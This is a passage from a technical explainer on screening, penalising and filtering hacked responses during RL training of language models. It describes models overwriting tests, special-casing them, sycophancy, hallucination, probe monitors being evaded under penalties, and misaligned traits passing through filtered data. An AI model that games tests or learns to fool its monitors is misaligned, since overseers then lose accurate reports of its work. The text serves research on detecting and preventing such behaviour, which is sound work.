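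| | Overwrites among high-reward responses | Overwrites among low-reward responses | Pressure towards overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8 of 26 | 2 of 74 | +12.3 |
| Screening | 2 of 20 | 2 of 74 | +2.8 |
| Penalty | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0 |

Screening removes about three quarters of the pressure in this example. It discards most of the wrong answers that overwrote the tests but keeps every right answer, so overwriting becomes more common among successes than failures. The filter in *rStar2-Agent* had the opposite effect on tool errors.

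The penalty keeps all eight wrong answers in the group as failures, so overwriting is equally common among successes and failures. The update therefore does not favour overwriting.

Once the model habitually overwrites the tests, full hacks follow. Suppose it overwrites them in every response, its own tests always pass, and it solves 35% of problems. The other 65% of its responses are then hacks, and screening drops them all. The remaining responses are all correct answers that overwrite the tests. They have the same reward, so GRPO gives them zero advantage, and training on them does not discourage the model from hacking.

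With perfect labels, the penalty in this environment has the same effect as removing the loophole from the reward. A response earns 3.5 if it passes the real tests and 0.5 if it does not. Developers who had such labels could use them directly as the reward. The comparison therefore explains the mechanism well, but in practice the choice between the two remedies depends on how well each works when some labels are wrong.

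### When the monitor makes mistakes

Both studies simulated inaccurate monitors by flipping a random share of the perfect labels. If a monitor is 90% accurate, one hack in ten escapes the penalty, and hacks earn 0.8 on average. The monitor also flags one in ten honest attempts, which lowers their average reward. Wong and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average at a solve rate of 35%, which is typical when hacking breaks out.

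By the same arithmetic, honest attempts earn more than hacks at this penalty only if the model's solve rate is more than twice the monitor's error rate. The solve rate must be above 20% with a 90% accurate monitor and above 60% with a 70% accurate one. A larger penalty helps. At 4.0, a hack would earn −0.1 on average with the 90% accurate monitor, but each false alarm would also subtract more from the reward.

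Screening has no such break-even point. Dropping the hacks that the monitor catches does not train the model against them, just as masking over-long responses does not train it against those. Each hack the monitor misses still receives the full reward of 3.5. Screening can therefore slow the spread of hacking but cannot directly reverse it.

The December runs fit this account. Across all the monitors, there were as many screening runs as penalty runs, and hacking ended above 20% in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. A poor monitor can also screen out too many responses. In one run, it dropped more than half of them, and the few hacks it missed then made up a large part of each update.

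Screening has an advantage over penalties when the monitor raises a false alarm, because it only discards the sample. A penalty cuts the reward for a wrongly flagged correct answer from 3.5 to 0.5, so training treats it as a wrong answer. An honest wrong answer that is flagged gets −2.5, far less than other wrong answers. In the December study, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 4.3 points, so the benefit may be small.

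Strong penalties can do much more damage. One version in the November study penalised the model in proportion to the monitor's score, by up to twice the reward for correctness. In 40% of those runs, the model's accuracy fell to less than half its level before training.

### Probes and judge models

Real monitors repeat the same mistakes on similar responses, which makes their errors harder to handle than random ones. A model penalised by a monitor can learn to get past it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the flagged rollouts did not solve this problem in six small test environments (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

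Wong and colleagues tested two types of real monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model in training, and a judge is a separate language model (Qwen3 235B as standard) that reads the response. On held-out examples, the probe caught 51% of hacks and the judge caught 67%. Screening with either would therefore let many hacks through with full reward.

Penalties based on the probe changed the model's internal representations. The researchers ran the probe on the same responses using activations from the trained model and the original one, and its score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations. This shift can happen even when the penalty seems to succeed. In one run with a more sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, but by the end of training the probe caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%.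 If the model had started hacking later, that probe would have missed about half of its hacks.

No such shift occurred with screening. The shift tended to grow with the monitor's share of the total reward signal, and screening adds nothing to the reward. Hacking still occurred in the screened runs, so screening protected the probe's usefulness but not the model's behaviour. Screening brought no benefit with judge models.

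The two studies got different results with probe penalties. In the December study, no run with a probe penalty learned to hack, while one of the three runs with probe screening did. In the November study, models trained with the standard probe penalty consistently learned to hack. The December probe had been trained on examples of hacking in the same kind of environment, whereas the standard November probe had been trained on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy. The December penalty's success may therefore depend on already having examples of the hack.

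The November study recommends screening with probes at a low threshold, so that the monitor also flags many attempted hacks. The researchers tried this in a medical chat environment where the model answers a patient whose question suggests a diagnosis. The model gets half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. At the lower threshold, the probe caught 75% of sycophantic responses in a validation set but also flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. Screening at this threshold, with easier training questions, cut the rate of sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

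The same approach reduced hallucination by only 9 points in a third environment, where the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. A penalty would have worked slightly better than screening. As hacking emerged, the probe caught only about 30% of the hallucinated biographies. A better judge with a lower threshold, used as a penalty, stopped the behaviour.

Easier problems also made hacking less common without a monitor. Hacking emerged in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easiest set of programming problems, compared with all runs on the standard set. A hack gains less advantage when many of the other responses in its group are correct.

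Developers of larger models have also penalized hacks. During the reinforcement learning for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grader set the reward of each confirmed hack to zero before the system computed the group's statistics, so the hack stayed in the group as a failure. Confirmed hacks remained below 2% of rollouts throughout training. However, the developers had also removed loopholes from the environments before and during training, so the penalty may be only partly responsible for the low rate, and the figure excludes hacks that the grader missed.

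### Removing hacks before reinforcement learning

Filtering worked much better at an earlier stage of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the tests, and it earns a reward if the tests pass. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, so they can count hacks exactly.

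They first collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200 examples, were hacks. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, and the filter kept those examples because it checked only whether the tests passed.

These few examples had a large effect. When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini data and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking was close to zero when this second round began, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it rose to between 80% and 90% of responses during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

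The researchers then removed every hack from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reinforcement learning, with the loophole still open and no monitor. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method they tried.

Penalties also reduced hacking, but less completely than filtering did. The researchers started from the model that had trained on the hacks and cut the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and honest performance kept improving. Even with the largest penalty, a hack still earned more than a wrong answer, which earned nothing. The penalties were also applied to a model that had already learned to hack, while the model trained on clean data had not, so the experiment does not show that filtering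 is generally better than a penalty.

Filtering and penalties also need different information. To clean the data, developers must know which solutions are correct, but they only have to check a fixed dataset once. A penalty needs a detector that runs throughout training. In this environment the detector can simply compare files, because every hack edits something the model should have left alone. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where a one-time check is possible and using a penalty otherwise.

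Partial cleaning may be much less effective. In another experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% with the other two datasets. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% with all three, and the cleaner data only delayed the rise. A filter that catches half of the hacks may therefore delay hacking without reducing how often the model eventually does it.

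### Discarding and punishing in value learning

Discarding also worked better than punishing in value learning, a different kind of reinforcement learning. In value learning, an agent stores each step it takes in a buffer, along with the reward and the resulting situation. It uses these records to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and generally takes the action with the highest estimate.

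*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a filter for the buffer in small grid-based games. In one game, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary agent learns to press the cell repeatedly, which moves the box down.

The filter uses a forecast to decide whether to keep each new step:

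1. It copies the agent twice and trains both copies briefly, one with the new step in its buffer and one without it.
2. It scores the behaviour of both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value.
3. If the copy that trained on the new step scores lower, it discards the step and restarts the game. Otherwise the step goes into the buffer.

To save time, the method makes this forecast only when the reward differs from what the agent expected. Discarding every step with a surprising reward did not work as well, because it also removed useful discoveries, and the agent never learned the best strategy.

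The researchers also tried keeping the rejected steps and giving them a large negative reward, but this was less effective than discarding them. As punished steps built up in the buffer, they made both copies less likely to use the faulty cell. The copy that trained on a new hack then no longer learned to hack during the forecast, so its score did not fall and the filter could not detect that the step was harmful.

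This argument applies to a filter that works by forecasting, not to a judge that reads each response separately. The method also needs some initial experience without hacks, so that the agent's estimates reflect the intended task. Without it, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary one, but after 300 steps of practice in a version of the game without the faulty cell, the agent avoided the hack in every run. Opryshko and colleagues note that the filter would accept a hack that the agent's estimates already favour.

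### When filtering is enough

These cases differ first in where the behaviour comes from. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack from the fine-tuning data and did not find the loophole without it, so cleaning the data removed the cause. Clean data could not have protected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered a hack during reinforcement learning without seeing any examples and ended up hacking about 60% of the time. Qwen3-4B also found the LeetCode loophole by itself. Its policy produced new attempts at every step, and the screen had to handle each one.

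How much related behaviour the filter leaves behind also matters. In the LeetCode environment, the model often overwrote the tests in answers that were also correct, and screening kept those answers. o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not solve a problem, so removing its hacks probably removed nearly all the tampering. In the grid-based games, the filter restarted the game after each rejection, which also kept out whatever the agent would have done next.

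In the earlier example of 100 responses, if the policy overwrote the tests only in its eight wrong answers, screening would leave two failed hacks among the failures and no overwriting among the successes. The pressure would change from +2.8 to −1.0, so training would discourage overwriting. Before relying on screening, developers can therefore check how often an unwanted behaviour appears in responses that also complete the task honestly. If it is common there, they can widen the filter to drop every response that shows the behaviour. In the LeetCode environment, they could drop any response that defines run_tests(), whether or not its solution is correct, but few real tasks offer such a clear sign of the behaviour.

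Even a perfect filter does not remove a tendency that the model already has. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on stronger models' programming runs, and half of these runs contained hacks. After training on data without any of the hacks, the model rarely hacked in ordinary use. When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, the model hacked on about 30% of 99 test tasks, the same as before training. Following an instruction to cheat is different from cheating unprompted, and developers may not want a model to ignore such instructions. But the result fits how filtering works, since leaving out examples of hacking does not train the model to hack less.

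A much weaker filter removed a fifth of the hacks and left a dataset that was 44% hacks. The model trained on it hacked more often in ordinary use than models trained with the other remedies.

Ward and colleagues propose a third option, gradient routing, in which flagged samples stay in training but change only a separate set of added parameters. Developers then delete these parameters, which should remove much of the unwanted behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiment, the resulting model never hacked, even when the prompt asked it to. In a version of Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B, the method reduced hacking to almost zero and raised the solve rate by about 16 percentage points. However, models trained this way often learn the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, possibly because some useful learning ends up in the deleted parameters. The method can also fail if the hacks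 that the monitor misses are too different from the ones it catches.

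## What gets past the filter, and who would notice?

Training on responses whose final answers are all honest can still make a model less honest, because the model also learns from the reasoning and style of those responses. Filters make mistakes as well, and the responses they keep look better than what the model that wrote them usually produces.

### Clean answers from a bad prompt

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini short programming tasks along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each task was wrong, so the only way to pass them all was to write a special case for that test, which the researchers call a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, 28% of its responses were hacks.

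For each task, the researchers sampled ten responses and kept one that a judge model did not classify as a hack. They also searched the kept responses by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 responses.

The researchers then trained two copies of the model on these responses. The copy trained with the original system prompt hacked less often afterwards. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more often than the original model on new tasks of the same kind.

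The likely cause is the reasoning that comes before each program. Half of the kept responses mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. In one task, a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning mentions the option of adding a condition to pass this test, but its program is correct. The filter keeps this response because it checks only the program.

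The limit of 1/Z does not apply here, because the samples came from the model with one prompt and the training used another. If c is the system prompt, the target multiplies each kept response's probability by

π(y | x, c) / (Z π(y | x))

On a task with the average hack rate, 72% of responses pass the filter, so filtering can make a habit at most 1.4 times as common. Changing the prompt has no such limit. For example, if the model states an intention to pass the tests in 4% of responses without the system prompt, the 32% in the training data is an eightfold increase.

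The same data had mixed effects on other models. GPT-4o hacked more after training without the system prompt, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hacking rates to begin with, hacked less. A commenter suggested that a model that already thinks about hacking learns little from such reasoning and more from the honest answers that follow it. But all of the models hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training on the same responses with it.

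Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **The labels might be wrong.** The hand search makes this unlikely. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and the researchers needed no judge.
- **The filter might select unusual tasks.** Some tasks lend themselves less to hacking, and a filter keeps more responses to those. Keeping one response per task reduces this bias, but a task still drops out if all ten responses are hacks.
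- **Training and testing differ.** The researchers describe the two sets of tasks as identically distributed, but they removed hacks only from the training data. The same is true of any filtered dataset.
- **One comparison is uneven.** The post reports that the model trained on clean responses hacked nearly as much as one trained entirely on hacks. However, the second model trained with the system prompt in place, so it mainly learned to hack when told to.

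The most useful missing experiment is training a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

Changing the prompt can also reduce bad behaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes reinforcement learning in which the prompt used for the update is more permissive than the one used to generate the responses. This reduced deception and the gaming of tests, while using a less permissive prompt for the update strongly encouraged misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues tried a related method in Countdown-Code, adding a sentence to the training prompt that invited the model to exploit the loophole. Two models hacked almost every time during training, but almost never did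 so after the researchers removed the sentence. A hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret unless developers also report the prompt.

### Traits in unrelated data

A filter can remove every visible reference to a trait and still let the trait through. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write 30,000 sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

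Another of their experiments is close to ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded every wrong answer and every response that a judge model rated even slightly suspicious. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, some of which endorsed murder. Copies trained on the filtered answers of two well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

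Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, and a small amount of training then shifts the teacher's parameters by d. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step points in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

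d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

This is never negative, whatever the prompts are about, so imitating the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the rest of what the teacher learned. The argument covers small steps and complete imitation, so the experiments are needed to measure how much of the trait survives a filter.

The argument also requires the two models to share a starting point, and the experimental results mostly fit this. Traits passed between copies of the same model but not reliably between different models, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialisation. Putting the number sequences in the prompt instead of training on them did not transfer the trait, which suggests that the numbers do not contain it in a form that a model can read.

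Later work found that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests with small open models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every control. When the teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models, a Qwen and an OLMo, each with about 7 billion parameters.

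Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the 160-million-parameter models, and 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. A filter that reads one response at a time cannot detect a shift in frequencies, because no single response looks unusual. Comparing the whole dataset with one from a model without the trait might reveal the shift.

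The effect also appears outside artificial tests such as number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, despite filtering by fixed rules and by a judge model. It also presents a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance. Repeated training may not make the problem worse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven traits over repeated rounds of training, each restarted from the original model, in which the traits usually faded or held steady.

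A model that continues training on its own outputs already has whatever traits those outputs carry. Subliminal learning matters more when developers go back to an earlier checkpoint and train it on filtered outputs from a later one, as the ReST-EM and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 pipelines do. The two models share a starting point, so the filtered data could pass on some of the bad traits that the later model picked up, even though training restarted from a checkpoint without them.

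### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can accept flawed reasoning, as in the example of the sum from 1 to 20. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model solving a puzzle about finding a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the later deductions have no basis. The model still gives the right answer, two weighings.

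Let α be the probability that the model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning gives the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is

ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

Suppose ε is 5%. If the model reasons soundly on a problem 80% of the time, only 1.2% of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly only 10% of the time, that share rises to 31%. The filter still helps on the harder problem, because 90% of the responses were flawed before filtering.

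Ye and colleagues measured the problem in about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A Claude model judged that 26.3% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning. To remove such responses, the researchers developed PROF (Process Consistency Filter), which uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. PROF works inside a reinforcement learning run:

1. It samples more responses than the update needs and divides them into correct and incorrect ones.
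2. It averages the step scores of each response, with a deduction for responses that have only one step or too many.
3. Like PODS, it aims to keep equal numbers from each group.
4. From the correct group, it keeps the responses with the highest average scores. From the incorrect group, it keeps either a random selection or the responses with the weakest reasoning.

In the sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, whereas a random choice would be expected to remove 50%. By these figures, the flawed share fell from 26.3% to about 18%, but the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound responses. The process reward model is therefore only moderately good at telling flawed responses from sound ones.

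Even so, PROF improved both accuracy and reasoning quality in tests with Qwen and Llama models, and it did better than adding the step scores to the reward. Ye and colleagues explain that process reward models score unfamiliar responses inaccurately, and that a policy trained to maximise those scores learns to exploit the errors.

Filtering reduces this risk but does not remove it. PROF keeps the correct responses that the process reward model scores highest. By the earlier formula for traits, the update reinforces any feature that this model scores too highly. This effect is stronger if PROF also keeps the lowest-scoring failures, and weaker if it picks the failures at random.

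### When the filter makes mistakes

A monitor that misses some hacks may still make hacking rarer, depending on how often honest attempts succeed. To work out when it does, suppose the policy either hacks each task, which always earns full reward, or attempts it honestly, which succeeds at a fixed solve rate. A filter keeps full-reward responses unless a monitor flags them. The monitor's recall is the share of hacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest successes it flags.

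A hack survives with probability 1 − recall. An honest attempt survives only if it succeeds and the monitor does not flag it. If training copies the mix of strategies among the survivors, each round multiplies the odds of hacks to honest successes by

(1 − recall) / (solve rate × (1 − false-positive rate))

Suppose the monitor catches 67% of hacks, as the judge model tested by Wong and colleagues did on held-out examples, and wrongly flags 3.5% of honest successes. If 20% of honest attempts solve the task, each round multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest attempts by 0.33 / (0.20 × 0.965), or about 1.7, so hacking spreads. If 49% solve it, the factor is about 0.7, so hacking declines. The break-even solve rate is 34%. If hacks start at 1% of attempts, five rounds raise them to about 13% in the first case and cut them to about 0.2% in the second.

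This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the model learns which strategy to use but gets no better at honest work, that hacks always succeed, and that the monitor's error rates stay the same. The factor would fall if honest attempts improved, reaching 0.34 if they all succeeded, and would rise if the model learned to write hacks that the monitor misses. The false-positive rate matters much less. At a 20% solve rate, raising it from 3.5% to 5% increases the factor only from 1.71 to 1.74.

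The rule agrees with a broader theory of imperfect verifiers by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They analyse GRPO with a verifier that accepts some wrong responses and rejects some correct ones. Everything depends on

J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

If J is positive, the errors slow learning but do not change its outcome. If J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. In experiments that added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, the change occurred at J = 0, as predicted.

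Whether filtering encourages hacking depends on how often the filter accepts hacks compared with honest attempts. With the monitor above and a 20% solve rate, it accepts 33% of hacks but only 19% of honest attempts, because most honest attempts fail. The filter therefore favors hacking, even though the monitor is far more likely to flag a hack than an honest success. A monitor can perform well when developers test it on finished solutions and still let hacking grow on hard tasks.

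These errors are random, but an incomplete set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how accepting wrong programs affects training. Zhang trained small models with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task), and chose the main analyses before collecting the data.

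The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the model trained with them finished only 0.2 points behind the model trained with the larger test set. The analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. In the first of three model families, Zhang audited all 2,821 wrongly rewarded responses and confirmed that nearly half contained real bugs. Most of the others reflected quirks of the larger test set. The share of wrongly rewarded responses did not grow during training in any of the families.

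The result probably differs from the LeetCode loophole because these programs had no trick in common. They were real attempts to solve the tasks, with many different bugs, and the models already made the same mistakes before training. Overwriting the tests works on every task, but a bug that happens to pass on one task does not help on the next. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model might still find a pattern in what the tests miss.

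### Verifiers that are reliable in one direction

A failed unit test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass a few tests. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this asymmetry by comparing several incomplete verifiers with the true answers. The responses in the table came from Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Accepted responses that were wrong | Rejected responses that were wrong | Wrong responses caught |
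|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0% | 100% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 64.5% | 100% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Checks of format and rules | 73.0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks its own work | 46.3% | 95.8% | 12.5% |

The public tests for TACO and CodeContests catch almost the same share of wrong programs, but accepted programs are three times as likely to be wrong on TACO because its problems are harder. The figures imply that the model solves about 25% of the CodeContests problems and only about 6% of the TACO problems. When correct programs are that rare, tests that miss even a small share of the wrong ones accept more wrong programs than correct ones. Developers therefore cannot judge a filtered dataset by the quality of its tests alone.

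Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a verifier of this kind the wrong way round. It trains on the acceptances, which are unreliable, and discards the rejections, which are nearly always right. Xu and colleagues propose to do the opposite. Their method, NOPO, trains only on the rejected responses, with the loss

(2/β) ln(1 + (π_θ / π_ref)^β)

Here π_ref is the original model. With β = 1, the push against a rejected response falls to about a fifth of its initial strength once the response is a tenth as likely as at the start. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejected all 16 responses to a prompt, those responses have no effect, because nothing in the group indicates where the lost probability should go.

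The 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts across the five benchmarks before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The result depends strongly on the number of attempts, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong responses. The figures below are for CodeContests.

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts | Solved in 512 attempts |
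|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was much better with a single attempt, even though about a fifth of the responses it rewarded at the start were wrong. Accepted responses are therefore still useful, even if some are wrong, when users will see only one answer. NOPO needs a verifier that catches enough failures. NOPO came first in every case except the 8-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench, where the verifier caught 9% of the wrong responses. The study did not test plain filtering.

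Xu and colleagues warn that false acceptances become more common during training, as the policy learns to satisfy incomplete checks. Zhang saw no such increase. Whether they become more common seems to depend on the model and the task, so developers have to keep measuring a filter's error rates during training rather than rely on a single test beforehand.

### How filtered data hides failures

Suppose a model fails in 8% of its responses, and a filter catches 90% of the failures without flagging anything else. Out of 1,000 responses, it discards 72 failures and misses eight, so the remaining 928 have a failure rate of 0.9%. Someone who reads only the training data would conclude that the model rarely fails, because they wouldn't see what the filter removed. Users would still get failures in 8% of responses until training changes the model.

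The share of responses that a filter flags can fall because the model behaves better or because the filter misses more bad responses. Counting flagged responses doesn't distinguish the two. If the filter's recall falls from 90% to 50% and the model's behaviour stays the same, the flagged share drops from 7.2% to 4%. This looks like an improvement, but the training data has become almost five times as contaminated. The drift in probe scores that Wong and colleagues found under penalties could produce this pattern.

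The discard rate can still be a useful warning if there are other rates to compare it with. In the mathematics experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the same filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's responses but only 12% and 23% of those from the two well-behaved teachers. The kept responses looked harmless, and borderline examples seemed benign on manual inspection, so a developer who saved only the kept responses would have had no sign of trouble. Recording the discards would have shown that the misaligned teacher's responses failed the filter more than twice as often as the other teachers' did.

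To see what a filter is hiding, developers need to record several things before they apply it:

- the average reward, solve rate and failure rate over all rollouts, for each prompt or level of difficulty
- the number of rollouts that each rule discards, including crashes and time limits, and how these numbers change over time
- the prompts for which no rollout survives
- the monitor's full range of scores, and not just its yes-or-no decisions
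- the model version and the exact prompt that produced each rollout
- a random sample of complete rollouts, both kept and discarded

Someone then has to check the random sample by a method that the filter does not use, such as human review, a stronger judge or a larger set of tests. If D is the share of rollouts that the filter discards, the true failure rate is

D × (failure rate among discarded) + (1 − D) × (failure rate among kept)

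In the example, this is 0.072 × 100% + 0.928 × 0.86%, which equals the original 8%. Checking the discarded rollouts also reveals false alarms, which would otherwise make the model look worse than it is.

Failures are much easier to find before filtering. At a failure rate of 8%, a reviewer who reads 36 random rollouts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In the filtered data, where the rate is 0.9%, the reviewer would have to read about 350 to have the same chance. The 146 responses in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues were few enough for a careful search by hand, but most training sets are far too large for that.

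Developers can run some checks before training starts. Zhang drew 16 samples per task from the untrained model and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers can use such an audit to find the worst tasks and repair or remove them, but it will miss any hack that the untrained model never produces.

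No check of individual responses will find a trait that passes through harmless-looking data, so Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also track where models and their training data came from. In practice, this means testing both the data and the model that generated it. In their experiment, asking the teacher a few neutral questions would have revealed the trait, even though it was not visible in thousands of filtered mathematics answers.
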